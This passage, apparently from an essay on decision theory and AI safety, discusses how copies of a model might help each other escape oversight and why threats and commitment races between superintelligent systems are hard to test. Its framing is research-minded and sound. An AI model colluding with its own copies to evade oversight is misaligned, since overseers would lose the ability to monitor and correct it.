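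The two concerns overlap where copies of a model might help each other escape oversight. To address that problem, developers need to know how their models behave towards copies of themselves and how training changes that behaviour. They can partly find this out by experiment, without deciding whether FDT is true. Threats and commitment races between superintelligent systems are harder to study by experiment, because the first real test might come too late to correct a mistake.
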